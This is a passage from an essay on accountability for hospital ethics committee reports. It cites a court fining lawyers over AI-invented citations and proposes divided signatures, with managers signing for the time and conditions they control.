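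Courts have not found a simple answer either. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware federal magistrate judge found three lawyers at fault for AI-invented authorities but fined only two of them $3,000. The third, who was local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors. Sparing him was humane and rewarded his candour. A committee that routinely received drafts at the last minute should not expect the same treatment, because it could refuse to sign them.

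A divided signature would probably work better than a single or shared one. The physician would sign for the prognosis, the lawyer for the legal statements, and the social worker for the search. Each would vouch for something they had checked and could explain. The chair would sign for the argument as a whole and for having asked whether anything was missing, because an omission may fall outside everyone's part.

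The hospital should share responsibility with the people who sign, as law firms now do under Rule 11. Members can record a first judgement and learn to defend their reasons, but they rarely control how much time they have or what happens when they refuse. Those conditions depend on managers, so a manager should sign for them. In the ventilation case, that would have required a manager willing to state in writing that twenty minutes was enough.
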